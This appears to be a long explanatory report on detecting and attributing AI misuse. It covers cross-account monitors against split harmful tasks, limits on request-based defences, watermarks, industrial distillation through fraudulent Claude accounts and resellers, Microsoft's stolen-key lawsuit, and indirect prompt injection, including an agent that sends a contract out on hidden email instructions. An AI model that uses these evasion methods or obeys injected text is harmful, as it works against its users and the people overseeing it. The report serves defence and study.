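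TwinGate first uses a second encoder to check whether each new request is almost identical to an earlier one. If it is, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, so that a harmless question many people ask doesn't look like an attack. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the first encoder places it very close to an earlier one. It then stores the new request and the decision for later comparisons.

In the researchers' tests, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of the harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, attackers received between one and two answers before the first block. Attackers who knew how the system worked and adapted to it succeeded only 18% of the time.

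In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tackled the same problem with agents. They first built an attack in which a weaker model splits a hacking task among stronger agents in separate accounts, so that no agent sees the whole task. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier attacks.

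One defence gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar conversations from other accounts. If a group contains several moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. This happens rarely, so the defence barely slows about 99% of traffic.

The improvement was moderate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false alarms in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught about 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both with false alarms in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The researchers found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and attacks on a real service are presumably much rarer than one in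 a hundred.

Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months under 1,159 user IDs. The researchers had designed it for split tasks, so they were surprised that it also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks. The testers kept reusing variants of the same jailbreak after changing IDs, and the monitor flagged them more often as the variants accumulated. Switching accounts therefore doesn't fully protect attackers who keep using similar methods.

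### What a provider cannot learn from requests

In August 2026, four months after TwinGate, its lead author and other colleagues published a much more pessimistic paper, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They argue that no analysis of requests can fully solve the problem, however good the model doing it.

The bridge competition shows why. Suppose that on each of two days, five new accounts ask the five questions in the same words and at the same times. Monday's accounts belong to five strangers, and Tuesday's all belong to one pupil. The provider's records for the two days are identical, so any monitor must treat both days the same way. The only difference is that on Tuesday someone combines the answers outside the service.

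The provider can still block some of the questions, but honest users pay for it. Say that for every cheating pupil, 20 honest people ask the least popular of the five questions. To be certain of stopping the pupil, the provider has to refuse that question to all 21. If it refuses the question on half of the days, chosen at random, it stops the pupil half the time and turns away ten honest people on average. More generally, if *D* honest people ask the least popular question and the provider is willing to turn away *B* of them on average, the lowest success rate it can force on the attacker is

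1 − *B*/*D*.

Sun and colleagues prove this for an attacker who tries only once and whose requests look like everyone else's. The provider can do better if honest users keep returning through the same recognisable accounts while attackers use new ones, because it can be stricter with newcomers with little harm to honest users. But this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from what the provider blocks.

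The researchers tested the theory in a closed environment on 91 hacking-related programming tasks. Two commercial models had refused the complete tasks. The team also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code that the attackers needed. They tested ten policies, including adapted versions of TwinGate and of the grouping method from the distributed-agent study. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No policy stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

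Differences in the harmless traffic can explain why this result doesn't match TwinGate's earlier success. In the earlier test, that traffic came mainly from general collections of instructions and chats, while in the later one, many honest users wanted exactly what the attackers wanted. A real service probably falls between the two, depending on the subject. Many people ask how to read a file in Python, but far fewer ask about an unusual step in growing a virus. The later test was also deliberately hard on the defences, because it kept only the 262 of 491 candidate tasks that the attacker could split successfully.

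For comparison, the researchers included a hypothetical defence with full information about which accounts pool their answers. It stops every attack and never blocks a harmless request. The gap between its results and those of the ten real policies is the strongest experimental argument for making it hard for one user to create many accounts. The researchers recommend reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new identities, or control over how people use the answers. The 2025 study of covert misuse had already suggested that providers use identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get. It added that switching between accounts may leave unusual patterns, the sort of evidence a provider needs against thousands of fraudulent accounts under common control.

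### One key, thousands of users

Linking requests by account does not identify individual users when an application sends all of its customers' requests under one API key. In the arrangement Zhou and colleagues describe, the developer's software turns each customer's input into a prompt before the provider sees it, so the provider depends on the developer to tell customers apart.

Safety identifiers, the hashed codes that developers can send to OpenAI and Anthropic, are meant to fill this gap. Suppose a homework app has 5,000 pupils and one key. If the app sends the codes, the provider has a separate history for each pupil and can notice that one has asked for three parts of a bridge. Otherwise, every request goes into a single history, where all five questions may come from five different children within an hour. A monitor that counts parts would then constantly raise false alarms. A record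 of the 30 most suspicious requests would fill up with unrelated ones from among thousands of people, and might leave out a real attacker's requests.

False codes can do more damage than missing ones. A developer that attaches a new code to every request makes one person look like thousands of different users, which is the five-account problem on a larger scale. A dishonest developer could also attach an innocent customer's code to an attacker's requests, and the provider would then block the wrong person. The provider doesn't have the users' names, so it can't check whom a code belongs to. It can look for implausible patterns, such as 100,000 codes that each appear only once, but an app that doesn't require a login might produce the same pattern without any deception.

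Hashing also protects privacy less than it seems to. Anyone can hash a list of known email addresses and check whether any result matches a user's code, even though the hash itself can't be reversed. Developers can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the address before hashing it, but then one person's codes never match across apps.

### From a found text back to an account

An investigation can also begin with something the model has produced, such as a fraudulent email that a victim passes on. The simplest method is to search the provider's stored replies for the same text. An exact search fails if someone has changed a single word, so a better method is to search for short runs of words that the email shares with a stored reply. A 300-word email contains 293 overlapping runs of eight words. Changing one word alters at most eight of them, leaving at least 285 to match, but a thorough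 rewrite may leave none.

A match shows that the model sent the text to a particular account, but not who sent the email. Someone who received the email and asked the model to correct or translate it could have a very similar text in their log, so the investigator has to check which account had the text first and whether it appears in the log as a request or a reply.

A watermark could identify the account even after the provider has deleted its logs. A language model writes roughly one word at a time and usually has several good choices for the next one. A watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible words into two halves, differently at each position, and makes the model favour one half. The provider can hide a number in the text, such as the user's account number, by favouring the first half for a 1 and the second half for a 0. Anyone with the key can recover the number by counting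 how many words come from each half.

The number has to be long enough to tell all users apart. With *b* binary digits, or bits, a provider can distinguish 2<sup>*b*</sup> users, so it needs 10 bits for about a thousand users, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. All the bits have to fit into the same text, so a longer number leaves fewer words to carry each bit.

A simple calculation shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose that each word carries part of one bit, that it comes from the correct half 75% of the time, and that the provider decides each bit by majority. If someone later replaces half of the words, the replacements are correct only by chance, and the overall share of correct words drops to 62.5%. The chances of recovering the complete number are then as follows:

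| Users | Bits | Length of text | Words per bit | Unedited text | Half the words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 330 words | 33 | 99% | 48% |
| 1 billion | 30 | 330 words | 11 | 35% | 0.15% |
| 1 billion | 30 | 990 words | 33 | 97% | 11% |

The calculation assumes that the model always has a real choice of words. Computer code and lists of facts often leave very little choice, so they carry a weaker watermark. In some designs, the division into halves also depends on the preceding words, so replacing one word damages the signal in the words that follow. Error-correcting codes can repair some wrong bits, but they require extra bits.

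Misreading a user's number may be worse than failing to read it. Thirty bits give about 1.07 billion numbers, so with a billion users, about 93% of the numbers belong to someone. If the provider misreads one bit, it will probably accuse someone who had nothing to do with the text. Adding 20 check bits would reduce the chance that a random number belongs to an account to about one in 1.1 million, but the text would have to be longer.

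Watermarks are more useful when the provider already has a short list of suspects. If half the words in the 330-word text are replaced, the provider can almost never recover the correct number from among a billion. But the real author's number would still match about 206 of the words on average, while an unrelated number would match about 165. That difference is usually enough to pick the right account out of twenty.

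## Model copying through thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts

A company that wants to train its own model on Claude's answers may want millions of them, whereas someone who splits a forbidden task among several accounts may need only five. Nearly all of the company's questions can be harmless. According to Anthropic, several Chinese AI companies have collected answers on this scale through fraudulent accounts, often with thousands controlled together.

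Distillation is an ordinary technique. Black Forest Labs, for example, used it to make smaller versions of its own image generator, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Fortune (2026) described the accusations as part of a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Opening accounts with false names and stolen cards is fraud, whether or not distillation itself is acceptable. It is less clear whether a lab commits fraud or follows standard practice when it buys other people's conversations with Claude from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

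### Three disclosures

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, when *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. All three wanted Claude's most distinctive skills, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which is useful for training another model, and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

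Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made the second accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as Euronext reported. The operators mainly targeted Claude's abilities in software engineering and in carrying out long tasks on its own, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

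In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven labs based in China. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, which overlaps with the period in the June letter. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same three months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) in 17 days and 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. DeepSeek's daily average was more than five times the total number of exchanges Anthropic had attributed to it in the February disclosure. Anthropic gave no counts for SenseTime and MiniMax.

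Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own models' work. One of these customers, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model when they asked it to analyse surveillance data about one person. In such cases, the account belongs to the lab's network, but the request comes from someone who does not know they are using Claude. Banning the account barely affects that person. Anthropic also ends up holding private information, including passwords and company documents, from people who never agreed to its terms.

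Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, Euronext reported. After the White House accused Chinese entities of distillation in April, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

### Why limits on single accounts miss most of it

A provider's simplest defence against bulk copying is to limit each account's usage. The average number of exchanges per account gives an idea of how well that would have worked.

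| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million in a day | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
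| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |

Twenty-six requests a day is very little. An AI coding agent sends a new request for each step of its work, so a programmer can easily send more than 26 in a morning. If the traffic was spread evenly, Anthropic would have had to limit every account to 13 requests a day to halve the April–June campaign's volume. The operators could then have restored the full volume by doubling the number of accounts.

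Some accounts were busier than the overall averages suggest. In February, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. At Alibaba's peak, the average account sent a request about every 100 seconds, day and night. That rate would be odd for a person typing into a chat window, but normal for a business whose software uses the API. A usage limit therefore works better if the provider knows what kind of customer is using the account.

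Coordination is easier to see across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests in a coordinated way. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which a program divides work among many accounts so that the whole system runs faster and no single account stands out.

Timing alone is fairly weak evidence that two accounts are connected. Suppose each is active for 144 minutes a day. If their owners choose those minutes independently, the accounts will overlap for about 14 minutes on average. If one program runs both, they might overlap for nearly all 144. But if two unrelated people work the same eight hours, their accounts will overlap for about 43 minutes on average. A shared time zone can thus make strangers look connected, so the provider needs other evidence before it acts.

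Similar wording across many accounts is another sign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on complete and transparent reasoning. Any office might use such a prompt, but Anthropic saw similar ones arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A large company could also have hundreds of employees using one template and one company card, but it would have little reason to pose as hundreds of unrelated customers.

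Model copying is easier for the provider to counter than the split hacking tasks that Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied, in which an attacker needed only a few answers that many honest users also wanted. A lab that needs millions of answers has to keep sending requests, so patterns build up, and a provider that misses the first 10,000 requests can still act on the next million.

### How Anthropic connected the accounts to the labs

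Finding that 5,000 accounts belong together does not show who controls them. The registration details were little help because the services that opened the accounts used false identities and fake or stolen cards. Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata (information sent with a request besides its text, such as when it was sent and by what software), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

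Anthropic says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It claimed "high confidence" in all three attributions, the same phrase it used for its attributions in September.

So the usual method of tracing an account through its payments to a person failed, and the requests themselves revealed which labs were responsible. This kind of evidence depends on attackers being careless, and the labs can now read which mistakes exposed them.

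The strength of the evidence also varies. MiniMax's quick move to a new Claude model fits Anthropic's account, but honest customers also switch quickly to new models. A match with a researcher's profile is much more specific, though it may identify the sender of only some of the requests, because labs share networks. In September, Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to attribute individual requests, rather than whole accounts, to count each lab's exchanges correctly.

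### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published totals, dates and descriptions of the campaigns, but not the logs, account lists or metadata behind its attributions. It has good reasons to withhold them, since the logs contain other people's private data and publishing the metadata would help the labs avoid detection. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic can verify the count of 151 million exchanges or check how Anthropic attributed them to Alibaba. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to US models, but does not name the company, so journalists cannot look up its owners.

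Anthropic has an interest in the matter too. The accused labs are its competitors, and in February it argued that the attacks strengthened the case for US controls on chip exports, which it already supported.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attacks in February, according to Lawfare. Google described one that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. These reports make it more believable that such attacks happen, but they do not confirm Anthropic's figures for any one lab.

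In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of distillation. Anthropic had already named all of them except StepFun. The US agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

The agencies' advisory is only partly independent evidence if they relied on the AI companies' own records. Some of its dates also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged several campaigns into one.

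It is harder still to determine how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic says its research found that a lab can gain significantly from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Even if that is right, the number of exchanges does not show how much of the data a lab used, or how good its model would have been without that data.

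### The market in resold access

Most labs could get access through resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", which use accounts registered abroad, instead of opening accounts themselves. Qian argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic and the White House misread this market by treating it as something a few labs built for distillation. Students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers also use it because they cannot buy Claude directly.

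The sellers operate fairly openly. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants resell access to US models. Most transfer stations are technically illegal in China too, because AI services must register there, but Qian found that small ones usually go unpunished.

Some merchants in this market supply accounts and payment cards, others combine hundreds of accounts into a pool, and a third group runs the websites where customers buy access. Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 services in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* and found that the ten cheapest typically charged 94% to 98% less than the official price. One package offered $3,333 worth of Claude usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. Qian gives a more typical discount of 70% to 90%.

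There is also a less extreme market in unused credits. Startups often receive more AI credits than they need, and brokers buy and resell the surplus. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) reproduces an offer of credits at 40% to 50% below list price. The original account holder in such a deal may be a real company that passed every check.

A reseller that charges 5% of the official price cannot be paying for usage in the normal way. If an account provides usage officially priced at $100 before Anthropic bans it, customers have paid $5 for that usage. The reseller must get both the account and the usage for less than $5, or earn money from something else. Qian's explanations include free trial credits, discounts meant for students or businesses, flat-rate subscriptions shared among many people, and stolen cards. In the simple cost model of a ban, all of these reduce the price of a replacement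 account.

Some resellers also cheat their customers by substituting a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 answered 37% of the questions on a medical test correctly, compared with about 84% for the real one. Others may sell their customers' conversations, which would let an AI lab obtain Claude's outputs without having an account that Anthropic could ban. Chinese developers told Qian that the profit comes from these logs, but she could not verify that resellers collect and sell them systematically. Anthropic's claim about SenseTime, published some months later, would be an example of such a sale if true.

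Banning individual accounts does little damage to a business organised this way. When Anthropic bans an account, the pool's software reroutes the requests through another, and the merchants supply a replacement. According to Qian, even if a whole transfer station closes, someone can set up a new one within hours. In February, Anthropic described these networks as "hydra clusters" and said that one of them managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

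That network also mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Suppose a network has 20,000 accounts and handles a million requests a day, a tenth of them from a lab distilling Claude. If it distributes them evenly, each account sends 50 requests a day, only five of them from the lab. A reviewer who looks at a single account will see a busy user with varied interests, but one who compares all the accounts can find 100,000 similar requests. Banning the network will also cut off the customers who sent the other 900,000. These customers were breaking Anthropic's regional rules but not copying its model, and many only wanted help with their code.

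The mixing also makes usage statistics less reliable. Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026 and suggests that Chinese users are part of the reason. Most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

### Countermeasures

After the February campaigns, Anthropic introduced stricter checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These routes offer cheap or expanded access to people with good reason to want it, so the stricter checks also make access somewhat harder for real students and researchers. Anthropic can now also require identification from the holder of an account that shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

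Anthropic now tries to find the organisation behind a group of proxy accounts first, so that it can remove them together, rather than relying on banning them one by one. An early ban can warn the operators before the provider has found the rest of the group, but waiting gives the lab copying the model more time to collect answers. At its peak rate, Alibaba would have collected about 20 million exchanges during a week of investigation.

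Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer, is especially valuable to a lab, so Anthropic now shows only a summary of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers. This could spoil a lab's data without alerting it, but it is a troubling penalty for a customer suspected by mistake, who may rely on the slightly worse answers and, unlike someone who loses an account, may not know to appeal.

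The agencies also want AI companies, cloud providers and services that combine several models to compare what they see. Since at least February, Anthropic has been sharing technical indicators, such as network addresses or recurring patterns in requests, with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. If one company finds a fraudulent group and passes on its addresses, another can search its own logs for them. The White House promised in April to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate.

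Zhipu's campaign shows why one company's records may not reveal a whole operation. Anthropic says that Zhipu collected answers to hacking exercises from another US lab's top model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so each lab had only part of the operation in its logs. Sharing information between companies also has drawbacks. Indicators become less useful when a network changes addresses, and if one company wrongly labels a customer as a distiller, others may ban that customer as well.

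Several writers want the government to punish the people behind the accounts. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue resellers. An article in Just Security focuses on the labs and proposes adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, and issuing a new sanctions order. Such penalties could hurt large companies such as Alibaba, which do business abroad, but a small reseller in Beijing can close and reopen under another name. Action against resellers would therefore probably have to target the companies that supply their cards, servers and accounts.

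Commentators in Lawfare doubt that government action would have much effect. They expect the market to adapt to anything short of a complete ban because there is so much money to be made. They concede that the June export controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of those models, but only because the controls stopped nearly everyone from using them.

The best evidence that any safeguard works comes from Zhipu. Its employees first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, but Fable's cybersecurity safeguards disrupted so much of the attack that they gave up. They then took what they wanted from an older Claude model and the other US company's model, because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable to train its Kimi K3 model, which suggests that Fable's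 other abilities were less well protected. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public.

Bans have worked less well. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. The campaign also seems to have grown after Anthropic complained to the senators. Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, about 640,000 a day. It later counted 151 million for May to July. Even if that total includes all of the first 28.8 million, at least 122 million must have taken place between 6 June and the end of July, about 2.2 million a day. The real increase may be smaller, because Anthropic may have found more of the earlier traffic after it wrote the letter.

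Resale prices are a way to judge, without relying on Anthropic's records, whether bans and sign-up checks have made accounts scarce. If they had, resellers would have to charge more. In June, four months after Anthropic announced stricter checks, Lenhard could still find access at 2% of the official price, although the cheapest sellers are also the most likely to use stolen cards or substitute another model. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported that the market had expanded rapidly.

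## Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys to its AI service

Microsoft alleges that a group it calls Storm-2139 stole API keys from honest customers and resold the access to people who wanted images that Microsoft forbids. The group thus allegedly used real customers' accounts, whereas most of the accounts behind the large-scale copying of Claude were opened with false details. Microsoft sued, and its court papers and posts show in unusual detail how a company can trace the use of a stolen key to a named person.

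### Keys that pointed to the victims

The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), customers had to give accurate names, locations and contact details and meet extra eligibility criteria. After that, a program could identify itself with a key of 52 random letters and digits. There are more than 10<sup>80</sup> possible keys, so guessing one is impractical and a thief has to copy it from somewhere.

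In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident response team learned that someone was using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. Microsoft later wrote that the team revoked the key, but that more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

Microsoft said in public posts that customers had left the keys exposed on public websites, but it said in its complaint that exactly how the group obtained all of them is unknown. Programmers sometimes publish code with a key still in it, and thieves use software to search for these keys. Keys also leak in data breaches, and at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data.

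The group's tools attached a stolen key to each request and sent it through a relay server, so users needed no account and little technical skill. Microsoft alleges that users made thousands of harmful images. Three of the seven users in the amended complaint apparently made nothing forbidden and are accused only of using the service without permission.

Every request used a valid key stolen from a customer. Microsoft keeps prompts and images for up to 30 days and stores them by customer, so its records led to the victims, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Its checks on new customers had worked, but they identified the owners of the keys rather than the people using the stolen keys.

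Microsoft's normal response to abuse is also aimed at the customer. Once staff confirm a pattern of abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If a thief is responsible, the email alerts the victim, who can then replace the key. But if the abuse is severe or continues, Microsoft may suspend access, and then the victim loses the service while the thief moves on to another key. Some approved customers can also turn off abuse monitoring. Microsoft then stores no prompts, so a thief who stole one of their keys would leave much less evidence.

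Microsoft attaches metadata called Content Credentials to images made with its AI, which helped investigators establish where many of the group's images came from. But the metadata identifies the service that made an image, not the user, and people can remove it. Even a watermark containing an account number would have identified the customer whose key the group had stolen.

### The legal claims and the seizure

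Microsoft filed its complaint against ten unnamed people on 19 December 2024, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported. It sued in a federal court in Virginia, where the relay had saved images to a rented computer. The group had also used ".org" and ".net" web addresses, which are managed by companies in Virginia. Because of these connections, Microsoft could argue that the court had jurisdiction before it knew where any of the defendants lived.

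Requiring a key did not keep the group out, but some of the claims in Microsoft's complaint depend on that requirement. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, Microsoft argues that its AI servers are not open to the public because users must authenticate, so using someone else's key is unauthorised access. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, it argues that the key system protects its copyrighted software, and it accuses the defendants of bypassing that protection and supplying tools for doing so.

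Microsoft also used RICO, a law against organised crime, to treat the people who made, sold and used the tools as members of a single enterprise. Under Virginia law, it claimed trespass on its computers and interference with its customers' contracts. The interference claim is useful because thieves who use a customer's key may never have agreed to Microsoft's terms, so Microsoft may be unable to sue them for breach of contract. Microsoft did claim breach of contract in a 2026 suit against two people it accused of opening more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime*.

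The trademark claim looks weaker. Microsoft objected that the images carried metadata naming Microsoft as their source, but its own service had made the images and added the metadata.

For the copyright-law violations, Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each of the two claims. It would probably struggle to collect that from people in several countries, including Iran. Microsoft benefited sooner from a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let it seize a website the group relied on. When the filings became public on 10 January 2025, Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would let the company gather evidence about who ran the operation and how it made money.

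Microsoft had used this approach against malware for years. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* explains that those lawsuits target the domain names and network addresses that criminals use to control the malware. A company can find these names and addresses without knowing who the criminals are.

Seizures can also harm innocent people, particularly when the court hears only one side. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a judge to let it take over domains belonging to No-IP, an internet company, without warning No-IP first. Just over a week later, Microsoft admitted that No-IP had not been involved with the criminals it was pursuing, as the digital rights group EFF pointed out in a critical article. A mistaken seizure can affect everyone who relies on the service, rather than the one customer usually affected by a mistaken ban.

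### From aliases to names

On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Until then, it had called them John Does in court and had known some of them by aliases such as "Fiz" and "Drago". Microsoft said in its amended complaint that it learned the names through "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which a party can demand records from others, including companies that are not being sued.

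The group also helped to identify its own members. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that after the seizure and the release of the court papers, people on channels that Microsoft was monitoring began guessing who the John Does were. One anonymous post claimed that Fiz had left a real first name on two sites for programmers, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile with that name. Some members published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers then received emails from suspected members who blamed each other, including one on 11 January that accused Drago of selling access to Azure.

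The people sending tips had an obvious reason to blame someone else, and a first name that matches a LinkedIn profile proves very little. Microsoft may have stronger evidence from the seized website or from discovery, but it has not published it. In the complaint, Microsoft often writes only that a defendant "appears to reside" in a country. Naming the wrong person would also do more damage than a wrongful ban, because a public court file would link that person's name to sexual images and organised crime.

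In January Masada described the group as foreign-based, but by the end of February Microsoft had identified members in Illinois and Florida. It withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it dropped its civil claims against the Illinois member but kept the option of bringing them again.

The lawsuit did not reach most of the users. According to one of the emailed tips, a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, but if it is roughly right, the seven users in the amended complaint are about 0.2% of the total.

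The case has no publicly reported outcome. In May 2025 Microsoft wrote that it was referring people in the United States and elsewhere for criminal charges. As of July 2026, Microsoft's list of its cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, included the seizure but no judgment or arrest in this case, although it included arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases. Law360's page tracking the lawsuit, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), still listed the seven users without names in December 2025.

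If the defendants never respond, Microsoft can ask for a default judgment, which a court can grant without a trial. The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, granted one in a 2019 Microsoft case against two unnamed defendants, and its *Order* (2021) also made the injunction in that case permanent. A similar outcome here would strengthen Microsoft's legal position, but its evidence against the four people it named would remain untested.

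### Seven months of work compared with a ban

Revoking a key is quick, and Microsoft did it soon after discovering the first theft. According to the complaint, the group used stolen keys from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, about seven and a half weeks. Microsoft believes the abuse would have continued if it had not replaced the affected customers' credentials. It filed the lawsuit three months later and named the four defendants seven months after the first recorded use of a stolen key. Its staff and outside lawyers spent months on the investigation.

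So the lawsuit was not what stopped the use of those keys. Microsoft sued because it expected the group to resume once it had new ones. The group seems to have kept operating after it lost its keys, since Microsoft alleges that the scheme continued until at least January 2025, when the seizure became public.

In the simple cost model of a ban, an attacker pays for usage and for replacement accounts. With stolen keys, the victim pays for the usage, and the attacker only has to find or buy another key, which may cost almost nothing if careless programmers keep publishing them. Revoking keys faster still limits the damage, but it doesn't make the next attempt much more expensive. The lawsuit was meant to impose losses that a new key could not reverse, such as the loss of the website and of the members' anonymity.

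It is hard to tell how well this worked. Microsoft presents the group's infighting as evidence of a powerful deterrent, but it selected the messages it published and has not given figures for later key thefts. It has better evidence from its action against Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based business that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft says that seizing the business's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

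Few AI providers could do the same. Microsoft has its own cybercrime unit and long experience with these cases. A small provider that finds a stolen key would probably revoke it, tell the customer and perhaps call the police.

### When the honest user's own session carries the attack

Using a stolen key often leaves signs, such as requests from an unfamiliar network or an unusual change in the customer's requests. Indirect prompt injection may leave neither of these, because the attack runs inside the victim's real session.

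Such an attack begins with instructions hidden in a web page or email that the user's AI agent reads. The model receives the user's request and this outside material as text, and it does not always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

Suppose Maria asks an AI agent to summarise her morning's email. One message contains hidden text telling the agent to find the company's latest contract and send it to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it uses Maria's login, on her laptop, to open a file she is allowed to read. A log organised by account will show that Maria's session sent the contract to a stranger, although she didn't ask for this and may not know it happened.

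In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. A single email with hidden instructions could cause Copilot to leak private information when the user later asked it an ordinary question. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers, so EchoLeak is evidence only that the attack was possible.

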